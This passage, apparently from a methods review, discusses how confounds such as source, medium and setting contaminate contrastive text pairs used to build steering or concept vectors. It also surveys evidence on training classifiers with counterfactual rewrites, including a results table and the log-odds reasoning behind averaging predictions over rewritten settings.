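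A text's source can affect a model's activations more than the text's emotion does. Keeman compared the vignettes without emotion words to ordinary crowdsourced texts that contained them. In four of six models, the activations grouped more strongly by collection than by emotion. The collections differed in wording and authorship, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused this grouping.

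A researcher can reduce such traces by having the same model rewrite both versions from a third text, then check for any that remain by comparing the versions' length and vocabulary. Matton and colleagues also compare how probable a language model finds each version. A large, consistent difference in probability suggests a fault but doesn't prove one, because the concept itself can make a text less probable. For example, a version that describes a theft may be less probable than one that describes an automatic deposit because theft is a less likely event.

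Some published pairs have a more basic fault, because their instructions change the audience and the medium along with the concept. In one example from *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026), the formal prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance, and the informal one asks for a text message to a friend about the quarter. The difference between them therefore includes medium and audience as well as formality. Asking for two emails to the same manager, one formal and one casual, would avoid this. The paper's agreeableness example is much better matched, since both prompts ask for a reply to a colleague's proposal, one supportive and one critical.

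Steering tests may not reveal the confound. Venkatesh and Kurapath built vectors for five traits from 50 pairs each, then added random directions at right angles to them. Automatic classifiers rated the steered text almost the same with these additions as without them. They conclude that many different vectors can produce the same behaviour, so successful steering does not show what a vector represents. However, the classifiers measured only the target trait, so they might have missed other changes, such as a shift towards the style of an email.

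### Training on rewritten texts

Researchers have tested matched rewriting most thoroughly as a way to train ordinary text classifiers. They call the rewritten texts counterfactuals, because each shows what the original might have been like with a different label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to revise texts to fit a different label while keeping them coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Classifiers trained on the original texts failed on the revised ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both did well on both, and relied less on irrelevant clues such as a film's genre.

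Two later studies also support the approach. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, used information about which texts were paired to train the classifier. Their method encourages the classifier's output to change along the direction from one text to its counterpart, and it improved results on test data unlike the training data. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) shows the value of checking the rewrites when the task is to judge sentiment towards one aspect of a product or service.

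| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary tests (%) | Score on counterfactual pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 87.2 | 62.8 |
| With rewrites from prompting alone | – | 68.7 |
| With validated rewrites | 88.4 | 74.6 |

The gain is largest on tests that resemble the added training data, so it doesn't show how much the rewrites would help with other kinds of text.

Other results are less favourable. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested rewritten texts on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Adding rewrites to the training data helped classifiers on texts from other sources, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary new examples. The rewrites also made classifiers less reliable on some deliberately difficult examples. The paper still recommends rewritten texts for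 testing.

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation for the mixed results. Using a simplified mathematical example and two datasets of human-written rewrites, they found that the properties people edited were reliable signs of the label. But training on the rewrites could keep a classifier from learning other reliable signs that people had left unchanged, and could strengthen misleading correlations already in the data.

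The subtraction at the start of this section has the same weakness. It cancels everything the two versions share, including any part of the concept the writer left unchanged. Suppose someone turns frightened stories into calm ones by replacing "trembled" with "smiled", but keeps the short sentences and the character's repeated glances at the door. These signs of fear then cancel, and the fear vector captures only the difference between trembling and smiling. To capture more of the concept, the writer would have to vary how fear shows, through actions in some pairs and through thoughts, speech or pacing in others, not just repeat the same replacements in more settings.

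None of these five studies built concept vectors, so they provide only indirect evidence about such vectors. Classifiers can also improve just from having more texts, which may be why ordinary new examples worked as well as rewrites in one study. But having more texts would not correct a confounded vector.

Rewriting can also change the confound and keep the concept. Matton and colleagues do this after training, when a classifier already relies on a confound. For a fear classifier, the method would work as follows:

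1. Have a language model rewrite each new story once for every setting, keeping the fear or joy unchanged.
2. Run the classifier on all the versions.
3. Average its predicted probabilities, for example with equal weights.

The mathematics shows why this can work. Suppose the content that conveys the emotion does not otherwise depend on the setting. Placing a story in setting s then shifts the classifier's log-odds of fear by

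λ(s) = log (share of fear texts in s / share of joy texts in s)

If 90% of the fear texts and 10% of the joy texts in training took place in hospitals, the shift is log 9, or about 2.2, for a hospital and −2.2 for a wedding. Every story gets both shifts, whatever its original setting, so the average ranks the stories exactly as a classifier without the confound would. In tests on two text-classification tasks with six language models, a version of the method that chooses the weights automatically often performed nearly as well as training on balanced data.

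The guarantee holds only if every setting occurs with both labels in the training data and the rewrite changes nothing but the setting. Swapping the pronouns in a biography comes close to meeting the second condition, but many changes of scene do not, as with the patient awaiting a biopsy result.
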